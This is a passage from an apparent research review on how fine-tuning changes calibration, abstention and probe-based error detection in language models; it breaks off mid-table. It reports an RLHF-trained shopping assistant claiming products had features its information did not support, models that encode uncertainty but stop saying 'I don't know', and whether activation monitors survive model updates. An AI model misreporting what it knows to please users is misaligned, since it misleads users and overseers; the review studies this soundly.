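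Hermes-3 got 95% of these requests right, but the dataset was so large that it still made about 1,800 errors. Only about 20 were type errors, so a tool-tuned model's errors can be easy to detect even when almost none are type errors. All five models fall between 0.92 and 0.98, which also leaves little room for specialisation to have the large effect that the paired comparison suggested.

The higher scores may come from having more training data, but Glaive's requests also differ from the benchmark's. When the researchers trained probes for wrong values on one dataset and tested them on the other, AUROC reached at most about 0.70 to 0.75, so much of what the probes learned seems specific to one dataset. Training the probes on random samples of about 86 Glaive errors would show how much of the improvement came from having more examples.

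On Glaive, type errors affected 19% of Llama's calls but only 0.06% of Hermes-3's, so most of Hermes-3's 38 type errors on the benchmark probably came from Java and JavaScript rather than Python. If so, they may be easier or harder for a probe to detect than Llama's, and the illustration above simplifies by giving both the same AUROC.

Some signals from hidden states need no labelled errors. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states of a few example requests for each tool and flagged new requests that were about equally close to two of these averages. On three models, this had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 before the model had written anything. The method targets errors in tool choice, so it is less suited to finding a wrong value in an otherwise correct call.

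Wu and colleagues also found that they could read the right tool from the hidden states of Gemma and Llama base models that were poor at writing tool calls. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much its hidden states reveal. But a separate text encoder given only the request predicted the right tool about as well, so the hidden states may mainly reflect what the user asked for.

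### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair test of specialisation would compare a general model with the same model after tool training. xLAM-2-8b is a better candidate than Hermes-3 because Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, trained the xLAM-2 family from Llama and Qwen instruct models, using simulated conversations and other tool-calling data. The error mix would still be a problem, since type errors make up only about 35% of xLAM-2-8b's errors on the benchmark.

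The comparison should therefore measure AUROC separately for each kind of error, on the same requests and within one programming language. Wrong values are the most useful kind to test. On the benchmark, Llama produced 54 of them and xLAM-2-8b produced 41, which is too few for a precise result. On Glaive, Llama produced about 2,200 and xLAM-2-8b about 1,000.

The correct calls also have to come from the same requests. On the benchmark, Hermes-3 answered at least 229 requests correctly that Llama got wrong, so its probe had to classify correct calls that had no counterpart in Llama's data. Ye and colleagues warn that the AUROC for a mixture of tasks can be lower than for any of the tasks alone, because the mixture also combines correct calls from different tasks. Researchers could avoid this difference by using only correct calls on requests that both models got right.

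Both probes should also train on equal numbers of wrong and correct calls. For the original pair, this would mean training Llama's probe many times, each time on 86 errors drawn at random from its 246, to see how much the score varies. Closely related requests should stay together in either the training or the test set, as in the experiments by Malagnino and colleagues, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising near-copies. If the specialised model's probe still did worse on wrong values under these conditions, that would be good evidence that tool training had made those errors harder for a linear probe to detect.

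## Medical models: confidence and readable errors after specialisation

Many language models have been fine-tuned on medical text, but researchers usually compare them with general models that also differ in other ways. The same problem weakened the tool-calling comparisons. Two comparisons come close to matched pairs. The medical model was more overconfident than its general counterpart in one and slightly less overconfident in the other.

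### Two pairs of related models

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical model of the same size and architecture, on two tests built from terms in patients' health records. In the definition test, the model read a term in its original sentence and had to choose the right definition from five similar ones. In the jargon test, it had to decide whether the term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

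| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the definition test (1,495 questions) | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on the jargon test (2,990 terms) | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Jargon test: errors that only this model made | 197 | 368 |
| Ordinary words called jargon, among those errors | 1 | 367 |
| Average margin on those errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |

The gap of two percentage points on the definition test could be due to chance. It shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun deleted the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap on the jargon test was statistically significant, and Instruct stayed ahead with every prompt wording they tried.

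UltraMedical was also worse calibrated on both tests. Keng and Sun grouped the answers by confidence, as for ECE, and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence matched accuracy more closely in Instruct, while UltraMedical's high-confidence groups were less accurate than their confidence implied. If a hospital accepted only high-confidence answers, more of the answers it accepted would be wrong with UltraMedical than with Instruct.

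The margins in the table show the same problem in individual errors. A margin $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two options and corresponds to a confidence of $\sigma(m)$. The average margins correspond to about 84% confidence for Instruct and 95% for UltraMedical, so flagging answers below 90% would catch a typical Instruct error but miss a typical UltraMedical one. These figures cover only errors that the other model avoided. The accuracies imply that both models got about 1,035 other terms wrong, and their margins on those could be different.

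In 563 of the 565 disagreements, UltraMedical called a term jargon and Instruct did not. This could happen if both models ranked the terms in much the same order but UltraMedical gave higher "jargon" scores across the board. Such a shift could move errors past an old cutoff without lowering AUROC. Keng and Sun did not report AUROC, which would help show whether UltraMedical's errors were harder to rank or its scores had only shifted.

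Some of the 367 errors may not be errors. Every term came from a dataset in which experts had marked words that would be difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to a non-medical one in Wiktionary. So when UltraMedical labelled "tablet" or "vaccination" as jargon, its answer matched the experts' original judgement. Doubtful labels could also partly explain why both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The definition test doesn't have this problem, and UltraMedical was overconfident there too.

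To look for the source of the bias, Keng and Sun split each model's answer into contributions from 1,056 components: 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 32 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The scores for the answer options are a weighted sum,

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{j} w_j\,(U \cdot C_j),$$

where $C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U$ converts that output into scores for the options, and every weight $w_j$ is 1 in the original model. The components that did best on their own were largely the same in both models, and on the definition test the same four came out on top. Keng and Sun conclude that medical training mostly changed how strongly existing components contributed and did not move the knowledge elsewhere.

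They then fitted new weights on training examples and left the rest of each model unchanged. In UltraMedical, this reduced the weights of two components that pushed strongly towards "jargon" almost to zero, and accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. In Instruct, the same procedure only partly reduced the weights of these two components, and accuracy fell by one point. Both components were among the most useful for choosing definitions, so the problem was that they contributed too much on the jargon test, not that they were faulty in general.

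Like refitting a probe, reweighting uses only information already in the model, and it closed about half of the original gap. But Keng and Sun did not measure calibration afterwards, so they have only indirect evidence that these components caused the overconfidence. Their method also misses any effect a component has through later layers.

The two models may be less closely matched than their names suggest. *UltraMedical* (2024), which introduced the medical series, describes training the earlier Llama 3 versions from base models on about 410,000 medical and 190,000 general examples, followed by preference training. If the Llama 3.1 version followed the same recipe, it is a second assistant from the same base model, like Hermes-3, rather than a specialised version of Instruct. The medical model's overconfidence could then come from preference training, from fine-tuning on facts the base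 model already knew, or from something else in the recipe. Keng and Sun acknowledge this limitation and tried to train a controlled version themselves, but the results were not reliable enough to use.

In the other pair, by contrast, calibration improved after specialisation. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compares Google's MedGemma-27B with Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is based on, on eight years of the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. MedGemma was 2.3 percentage points less accurate, but its average confidence was 4.7 points lower, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed and ECE fell by 0.026. Both models were still heavily overconfident. Across the four models in the study, average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99 and accuracy between 0.62 and 0.76.

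MedGemma's lower ECE did not improve its exam result. Leaving out low-confidence answers did not raise the score, and the model's lower accuracy reduced it by about three points per 100 questions.

### Comparisons between less similar models

Larger differences appear in models that answer questions about medical images. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models 1,179 such questions and had them state their confidence. The table shows averages over three datasets.

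| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical, supervised fine-tuning | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 0.327 | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, reinforcement learning | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But Molmo comes from a different developer and has a different training history. LLaVA-NeXT is more closely related to LLaVA-Med, and the calibration gap between those two is 0.12, compared with 0.17 between LLaVA-Med and Molmo. In addition, the best-calibrated model in the table is a medical one.

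Accuracy could also account for much of the difference in ECE. If every model stated 95% confidence in every answer, an ECE of 0.443 would mean an accuracy of 51%, and an ECE of 0.277 would mean 67%. LLaVA-Med could then have the higher ECE only because it got more questions wrong. The AUROCs matter more for error detection, and they are all close to 0.5. Stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors in the general models too, so medical training could not have reduced its usefulness much.

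Models with no medical fine-tuning are also overconfident about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.19 to 0.34, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated. LLaVA-Med's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence about the effect of medical training unless LLaVA-Med is compared with the model it was fine-tuned from.

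Much of this overconfidence was easy to correct. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that converts confidence into a probability of being right. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. AUROC stayed the same because the curve doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. To improve the ranking, they added a signal calculated from sampled answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy. This raised AUROC by an average of 0.053. They did not test medical fine-tunes, so it is unknown whether these corrections work as well on LLaVA-Med.

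Text-only models give mixed results. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models, two of them biomedical, on 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical fields. They sampled ten answers per question and calculated semantic entropy from the options the models chose. The table compares the two biomedical models with general Llama models of the same size, at a sampling temperature of 1.

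| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | Biomedical | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Biomedical | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |

Compared with their general counterparts, the smaller biomedical model was more accurate and better calibrated, but the larger one was less accurate and worse calibrated. AUROC was only about 0.02 lower in both biomedical models. These models were built on Llama 3, while the general ones use the newer Llama 3.1, so even a consistent difference could come from the version change rather than biomedical training.

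Testoni and Calixto describe biomedical models as often overconfident, but in another of their tests the overconfident model was Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, rather than the biomedical OpenBioLLM. They had three of the 70-billion-parameter models produce a set of options for each question, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. OpenBioLLM's sets averaged 1.40 options and included the right answer 90.1% of the time. Llama's sets averaged 1.08 options and included it only 85.5% of the time.

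Results also vary by type of question, which averages don't show. OpenBioLLM was the most accurate of the ten models on questions about medical procedures, at 71.5%, but its uncertainty scores had the worst calibration and ranking in that category. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on procedures would therefore have less reliable uncertainty scores for detecting its mistakes on them than other models would provide.

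*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge short medical statements as true or false. Confidence matched accuracy better in two medical models, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, than in general open models from four families, although Meditron was still overconfident in the middle of the range. But the medical models judged 82% and 83% of the statements correctly, while the general families averaged between 59% and 71%. Three quarters of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 75%. The general models were apparently so poor at this task that we can learn little about the effect of medical training from their weak calibration.

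### Probes on medical models

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained linear probes on three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 21,000 answers from each. The questions came from two medical exam datasets (MedMCQA and MedQA) and two sets of PubMedQA questions about research papers. The probes used the activity of individual neurons in one feed-forward block when the model starts its answer.

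Across the settings tested, the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC lay between 0.76 and 0.81 in the medical models and between 0.84 and 0.87 in Llama. In the table of main results, the "dataset alone" column shows the AUROC, calculated from the published counts, of a rule that ignores the model's neurons and ranks each answer only by how often the model was wrong on that dataset.

| Model | Starting point | Wrong answers | Probe, all questions | Dataset alone | Probe, MedMCQA | Probe, MedQA |
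|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | LLaMA | 57.3% | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 | 55.7% | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.6% | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

The overall figures make the medical models' errors look easier to detect than they were. PMC-LLaMA got about 74% of the exam questions wrong but only 7% of the larger set of research questions, so a probe could score well just by recognising the kind of question. The PMC-LLaMA probe's overall AUROC was 0.767, barely above the 0.76 achievable by knowing only which dataset each question came from. On the exam questions alone (MedMCQA), the medical models' probes scored between 0.60 and 0.72, compared with 0.86 for Llama's, a much larger gap than the overall figures suggest.

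This gap is more likely to come from differences between the base models than from medical training. The medical models were built on models older than Llama 3.1, and the probes' overall scores rise from the oldest base model, the first LLaMA, to the newest, Llama 3.1. The study didn't include the original LLaMA, Llama 2 or Mistral themselves, so it can't show whether medical training raised or lowered the scores.

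Lack of knowledge could explain the lowest AUROC scores. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA got about 29% of MedMCQA questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model guesses, its hidden states are much the same whether the guess turns out right or wrong, so a probe can barely separate the two. A low AUROC in this case means that many of the right answers were luck, not that training hid the errors.

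Token entropy did even worse than the probes on these two models, with an AUROC of 0.31 for Meditron and 0.26 for PMC-LLaMA, compared with 0.71 for Llama. Values this far below 0.5 mean that wrong answers usually had lower entropy than right ones. Mixing the datasets may explain this too. If the models' answers to exam questions had low entropy and were mostly wrong, while their answers to research questions had higher entropy and were mostly right, then wrong answers would tend to have lower entropy in the combined data.

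A developer would notice the difference in error rates more than the difference in AUROC. With the cutoff set to catch 90% of errors, the published precision figures imply that Llama's probe would flag about 45 of every 100 answers and miss two errors, while Meditron's would flag about 68 and miss between five and six.

### Medical speech recognition

Speech recognition provides a comparison within one model. In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the words. They followed the second smallest, Whisper-Small, through two rounds of training. The first used 997 English recordings of people describing medical problems, and the second added 86 German recordings of one physician at work.

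Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the same 100 English clips, it fell from 19.87% to 13.61% after the English training and to 12.48% after the German recordings were added. Fine-tuning corrected mistakes such as "competition" for "concussion".

To test whether the encoder's hidden states still revealed errors, Kahali and colleagues ranked the clips by word error rate, labelled the best and worst thirds (33 clips each), and dropped the middle third. They averaged the hidden states over each clip and trained classifiers, or probes, on every layer to tell the two groups apart. They re-ranked the clips and refitted the probes for each version of the model. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines missed clips and false alarms for each class, then averages the two results. Guessing gives about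 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Word error rate | F1, best layer | F1, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.87% | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| After English medical training | 13.61% | 0.619 | 0.569 |
| After English and German training | 12.48% | 0.556 | 0.509 |

By the end, the classifiers did little better than chance. Similar classifiers still distinguished medical from general speech and English from German almost perfectly, so the hidden states had not become less informative in general. But those two tasks were easier because the recordings also differed in speakers and sound quality.

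Kahali and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened the simple cues to transcription errors. But the remaining errors may also have been fewer and subtler, which would weaken the probe even if fine-tuning had erased none of the cues. The worst third of clips was a different set for each version of the model, with milder errors each time. If all clips were equally long and the worst third contained every error, its word error rate would have fallen from about 60% to 37%. The clips average only about ten words, so many of the worst clips for the final version may have contained just two or three mistakes.

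Severe errors are also likely to be easier to find with this method. Background noise or an unfamiliar accent can affect a whole recording, so the effect remains when the hidden states are averaged over the clip. One misheard drug name affects only a fraction of a second, so averaging dilutes it. If training mostly fixed the recordings that the original model had misheard throughout, that change in the mix of errors would by itself lower the score.

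The second round of training supports this explanation. The hidden states before and after it had a similarity of at least 0.988, where 1 means identical, yet the best layer's score fell by 0.063. So a change in which clips count as "worst" explains the drop more naturally than a loss of information does.

The decline could also be due to chance. With 66 clips, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so sampling error could easily account for the drop in the second round. The total drop of 0.165 is about twice its standard error, which makes a real decline likely but not certain. The classifiers also trained on only about 53 clips in each cross-validation fold, with up to 50 features per clip, so overfitting is a risk here, as it was for the Hermes-3 probe.

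The researchers did not standardise capital letters or punctuation before counting errors, so a missing comma could count as a mistake. Fine-tuning may have removed many such differences by teaching the model the dataset's style, which would lower the word error rate without making the transcripts safer to use.

A stronger test would hold error severity fixed. With several thousand clips, researchers could compare those with exactly one wrong word against those with none, using equal numbers for each version of the model. They could also read the hidden states where the mistake occurs instead of averaging over the clip. The test could include the decoder too, since some of the remaining errors may arise there.

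## When a fine-tuned model stops saying it does not know

Fine-tuning can stop a model from answering "I don't know", as it did in both models that Wei and colleagues trained on reference answers. Some researchers argue that such a model still represents the limits of its knowledge internally, and that only its answers no longer show them. If they are right, a monitor that reads hidden states could detect when the model doesn't know the answer.

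### Abstention after domain fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, divide honesty into the ability to recognise what one knows and the ability to express it faithfully. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA and tested it on FalseQA to find out which ability fine-tuning damages. Some FalseQA questions rest on a false premise, and the honest response to those is to decline.

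They used two measures of honesty. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, $u$, minus the rate on answerable ones, $a$. F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. With equal numbers of both kinds of question,

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{u + a + 1}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a refusal gap of 0 but an F1 of 0.67, so F1 can rise simply because a model refuses more often.

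The model's honesty fell substantially during training on HotpotQA. Shi and colleagues then trained it on examples of when to say "I don't know", and its honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 gradient steps. They interpret this fast recovery as a sign that the model could still distinguish questions it could answer from those it could not.

But 60 steps might also be enough to teach a model to refuse more often, whether or not a question is answerable. In the paper's main results, this abstention training raised F1 on FalseQA from 0.565 to 0.686, while the refusal gap narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. If half the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that the model went from refusing about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones to refusing 86% and 65%. It refused far more often but was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. The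 quick rebound is therefore weak evidence about what the model knew.

### Probes for unanswerable questions

Linear probes provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues trained them on the fine-tuned model's hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. AUROC was high at every layer, so the model still encoded the distinction. AUROC also stayed high when they trained probes on the model before domain fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterward, which shows that the model still encoded the distinction in much the same way. Full fine-tuning gave the same result as LoRA. Probes for harmful requests or truthfulness need separate tests of whether they still work without retraining.

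*Don't Make It Up* gives a different account, in which ordinary fine-tuning shifts a model's activations and so undermines its ability to express uncertainty. Both accounts can be true if the activations shift mostly in directions that the probe doesn't measure.

A high AUROC can also come from the wording of the questions. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes for unanswerable questions on six open models. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.94 on SelfAware and KUQ, two of the five benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used to measure honesty. Both datasets combine answerable questions from existing trivia sets with unanswerable ones written separately, so a classifier can predict the label from the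 style of the question.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the questions, so a probe that recognised their style would keep working after almost any update. Wording doesn't fully explain the results on SelfAware, though. Probes there still scored 0.81 to 0.92 after Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict. The group did not test FalseQA, so it is unclear how much wording contributed to Shi's result.

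The probes also failed on some other kinds of unanswerable question. Probes trained on SelfAware, which includes questions with no known answer, scored 0.46 to 0.57 on mathematics problems with missing or faulty information. A developer therefore can't assume that one probe will detect every question a model should decline to answer.

### Restoring selected neurons

If fine-tuning only damaged the expression of uncertainty, a developer might be able to repair it without much retraining. Shi and colleagues tried to find the neurons responsible. For each neuron, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over 128 abstention examples ($s_{\text{hon}}$) and over 128 examples from the domain ($s_{\text{task}}$), then ranked the neurons by

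$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}.$$

The score is high for neurons that matter for abstaining but not for the domain task. The researchers selected the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each layer, then kept only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed them most. They returned these neurons' weights, 20% of the total, to their values before fine-tuning and added a correction so that the restored neurons would work with those that kept their new values. The repair took about four minutes, compared with nine for abstention training on 5,000 examples.

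The table shows results for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. Refusal gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | F1: fine-tuned | F1: repaired | Refusal gap: fine-tuned | Refusal gap: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 0.565 | 0.683 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| NEC (non-existent concepts) | 0.355 | 0.719 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 0.324 | 0.717 | 17.1 | 38.0 |
| KUQ | 0.685 | 0.829 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
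| SelfAware | 0.670 | 0.694 | 51.1 | 59.8 |

The refusal gap widened on four of the five benchmarks, so the repaired model became better at choosing when to decline. Its accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.3%. According to the paper's abstract, the method recovered about a third of the lost honesty, but the main results don't include the model before domain fine-tuning, so they don't show how much was lost.

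The repaired model also refused many questions it should have answered. If RefuNQ has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, its figures imply that the model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones and 41% of the answerable ones, compared with 20% and 3% before the repair. On the same assumption, it would have refused 71% of the answerable questions in FalseQA.

The choice of neurons mattered less than the method's name, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, implies. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the repair raised the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.520 to 0.728. When the researchers restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and applied the correction, F1 rose to 0.654, a gain about two thirds as large. Undoing part of the fine-tuning helps even when the neurons are picked at random, which makes it less likely that a small, distinct group of neurons controls abstention.

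### Claims and beliefs after RLHF

Preference training can also make a model's claims depend less on the information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit* with an AI shopping assistant. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had it (positive), showed that the product lacked it (negative), or left this unknown. A second model classified what the assistant told the user. The table shows the percentages for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

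| Assistant's information | Claimed present: before | After | Claimed unknown: before | After | Claimed absent: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Negative | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

Before RLHF, the assistant responded that it didn't know in 62.3% of the cases where the information was missing. After RLHF, it did so in 9.7% and usually claimed that the product had the feature.

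Liang and colleagues summarised the link between information and claims with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. For $n$ cases and three categories on each side,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those expected if claims had nothing to do with the information. $V$ is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the information fully determines the claim. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 0.278 to 0.334. $V$ doesn't measure honesty directly, because an assistant that always claimed the opposite of what it had been told would also score 1.

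For a user, the drop mainly made the assistant's claims that a feature was present less reliable. With equal numbers of the three conditions, the assistant's information supported 73% of these claims before RLHF and only 39% afterwards. Claims that a feature was absent became rarer but stayed about as reliable, at 75% before and 79% after.

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also gave it multiple-choice questions about the feature. They treated the probability of the first token of its response as its belief, $p$. After RLHF, it made positive claims much more often even when this probability was low. The paper concludes that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, more than it became confused about it. Its "Bullshit Index" is

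$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

This index can rise even when a model's beliefs still fully determine its claims. Suppose the beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model claims that a statement is true whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. The correlation between beliefs and claims is then 0.87, and the index is 0.13. If training lowers the cutoff to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. Part of RLHF's effect may therefore have been to lower the cutoff for a positive claim. The experiment also measures belief from the model's output, so it compares two kinds of output and doesn't examine hidden states.

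### Reported and represented uncertainty

Shi's and Liang's results both support the view that training can change what a model reports more than what it represents. Other studies have found the same kind of gap without looking at domain fine-tuning. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, while the model declined only 24.4% of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that reasoning models could recognise flawed questions but often failed to abstain. Fine-tuning may therefore widen a gap that already exists.

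A model's stated confidence also seems to depend on a different signal from the one a correctness probe reads. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found linear directions for both accuracy and stated confidence in three open models. The two were orthogonal, so moving a hidden state along one does not change its position along the other. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that confidence reports mostly reflect how committed a model is to its answer.

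However, much of the unreported information may still be available in the model's output probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and found most of it there, but a badly placed threshold kept it from affecting the answer. Probes added only 0.008 to 0.076 to the AUROC. Preference training did not cause the misplaced threshold, since a base model with 0.6 billion parameters already had it, though one with 4 billion did not. In cases like these, a developer could correct the threshold instead of using a probe.

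The main weakness of this evidence for error detection is that models also give wrong answers to answerable questions. A perfect detector of unanswerable questions would not flag the answer "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?", because that question is answerable. A probe that reads only the question, as Kamiński's did, also gives every answer to a given question the same score. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. This would help explain why Tan and colleagues found repeated errors harder to detect with a probe. Shi's results are therefore good evidence that unanswerable questions remain detectable after fine-tuning, but they don't show that wrong answers do.

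A probe can also read information that the model never uses. For example, the hidden states have to encode the words of a question even if the model doesn't use those words to judge whether it can answer. To show that a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Training stated confidence to match a probe

If a model's hidden states indicate when it is wrong but its answers don't, a developer could train it to state the confidence that a probe estimates from those states. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) tested this on eight instruct models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models stated an average confidence of about 95% to 99%, which left little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Linear probes on the hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the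 eight models. Shi's probes did not separate right from wrong answers, so these bear more directly on error detection.

The method trains a probe on the model's hidden states, turns the probe's score for each answer into a target confidence, and uses LoRA to teach the model to state that confidence. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers, so the training essentially closed the gap between the two. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.797, measured from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence values. Those probabilities also worked in cases where the written number did not.

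The improvement carried over to other factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.757 on NQ, a set of questions from Google users, and 0.834 on PopQA. Calibration still needed a separate correction, Platt scaling, which brought ECE to 0.042.

The study also tested whether the signal affected the stated confidence, using activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a network into another. Patching at the token where the model states its confidence had the expected effect in both directions (91% and 89%), while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. This supports the idea that the information was present in the original models but did not reach the token where they state their confidence. The experiment doesn't identify the components responsible. The patching also changed 17% of the answers, so it did not affect confidence alone.

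An earlier attempt shows that the choice of training targets matters. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers agreed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. A filter had removed the low-confidence examples, so the model had no examples of doubt to learn from. A revised version reached an AUROC of 0.774 on TriviaQA, but it gave every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95% and still lost 7.5 points of accuracy.

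Stated confidence can also be reliable at some levels and misleading at others. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's stated confidence was close to its accuracy below 50% but too high above that. Forecasts stated at 93% were right only 70% of the time. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe, and its AUROC fell to 0.587 on one group of questions. Ordinary training can improve stated confidence in some respects. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its answer probabilities more closely after instruction tuning and LoRA training.

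Developers who can read hidden states could run the probe and leave the model unchanged. Training the model to state the probe's score is more useful for people who see only its text. They would still need to check the stated confidence after any further fine-tuning, which could weaken the link again. The stated confidence also reproduces the probe's mistakes, so a wrong answer that the probe scores highly will still come with high confidence.

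## Probes left unchanged after a model update

Many developers keep using an old probe after they update a model, because refitting it means collecting and labelling new examples. Unchanged probes that detect unanswerable questions still worked after Shi and colleagues' domain fine-tuning. Unchanged probes for other properties often lose accuracy, depending on the kind of update and what the probe detects.

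### Twelve updates and four kinds of probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained linear probes on two instruct models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect four properties of a user's prompt. The privacy probes were trained to detect personal information, the harmfulness probes to detect harmful requests, and the high-stakes probes to detect situations where a mistake would be serious. The refusal probes were trained to separate unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan fitted the probes at six layers, with five random samples of the training examples at each layer.

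Duan then updated the models in 12 ways. Five were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing weights at lower precision (for example, in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16). Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety examples and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same fine-tunes with the added matrices merged into the original weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model. Three forms of quantization were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

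| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
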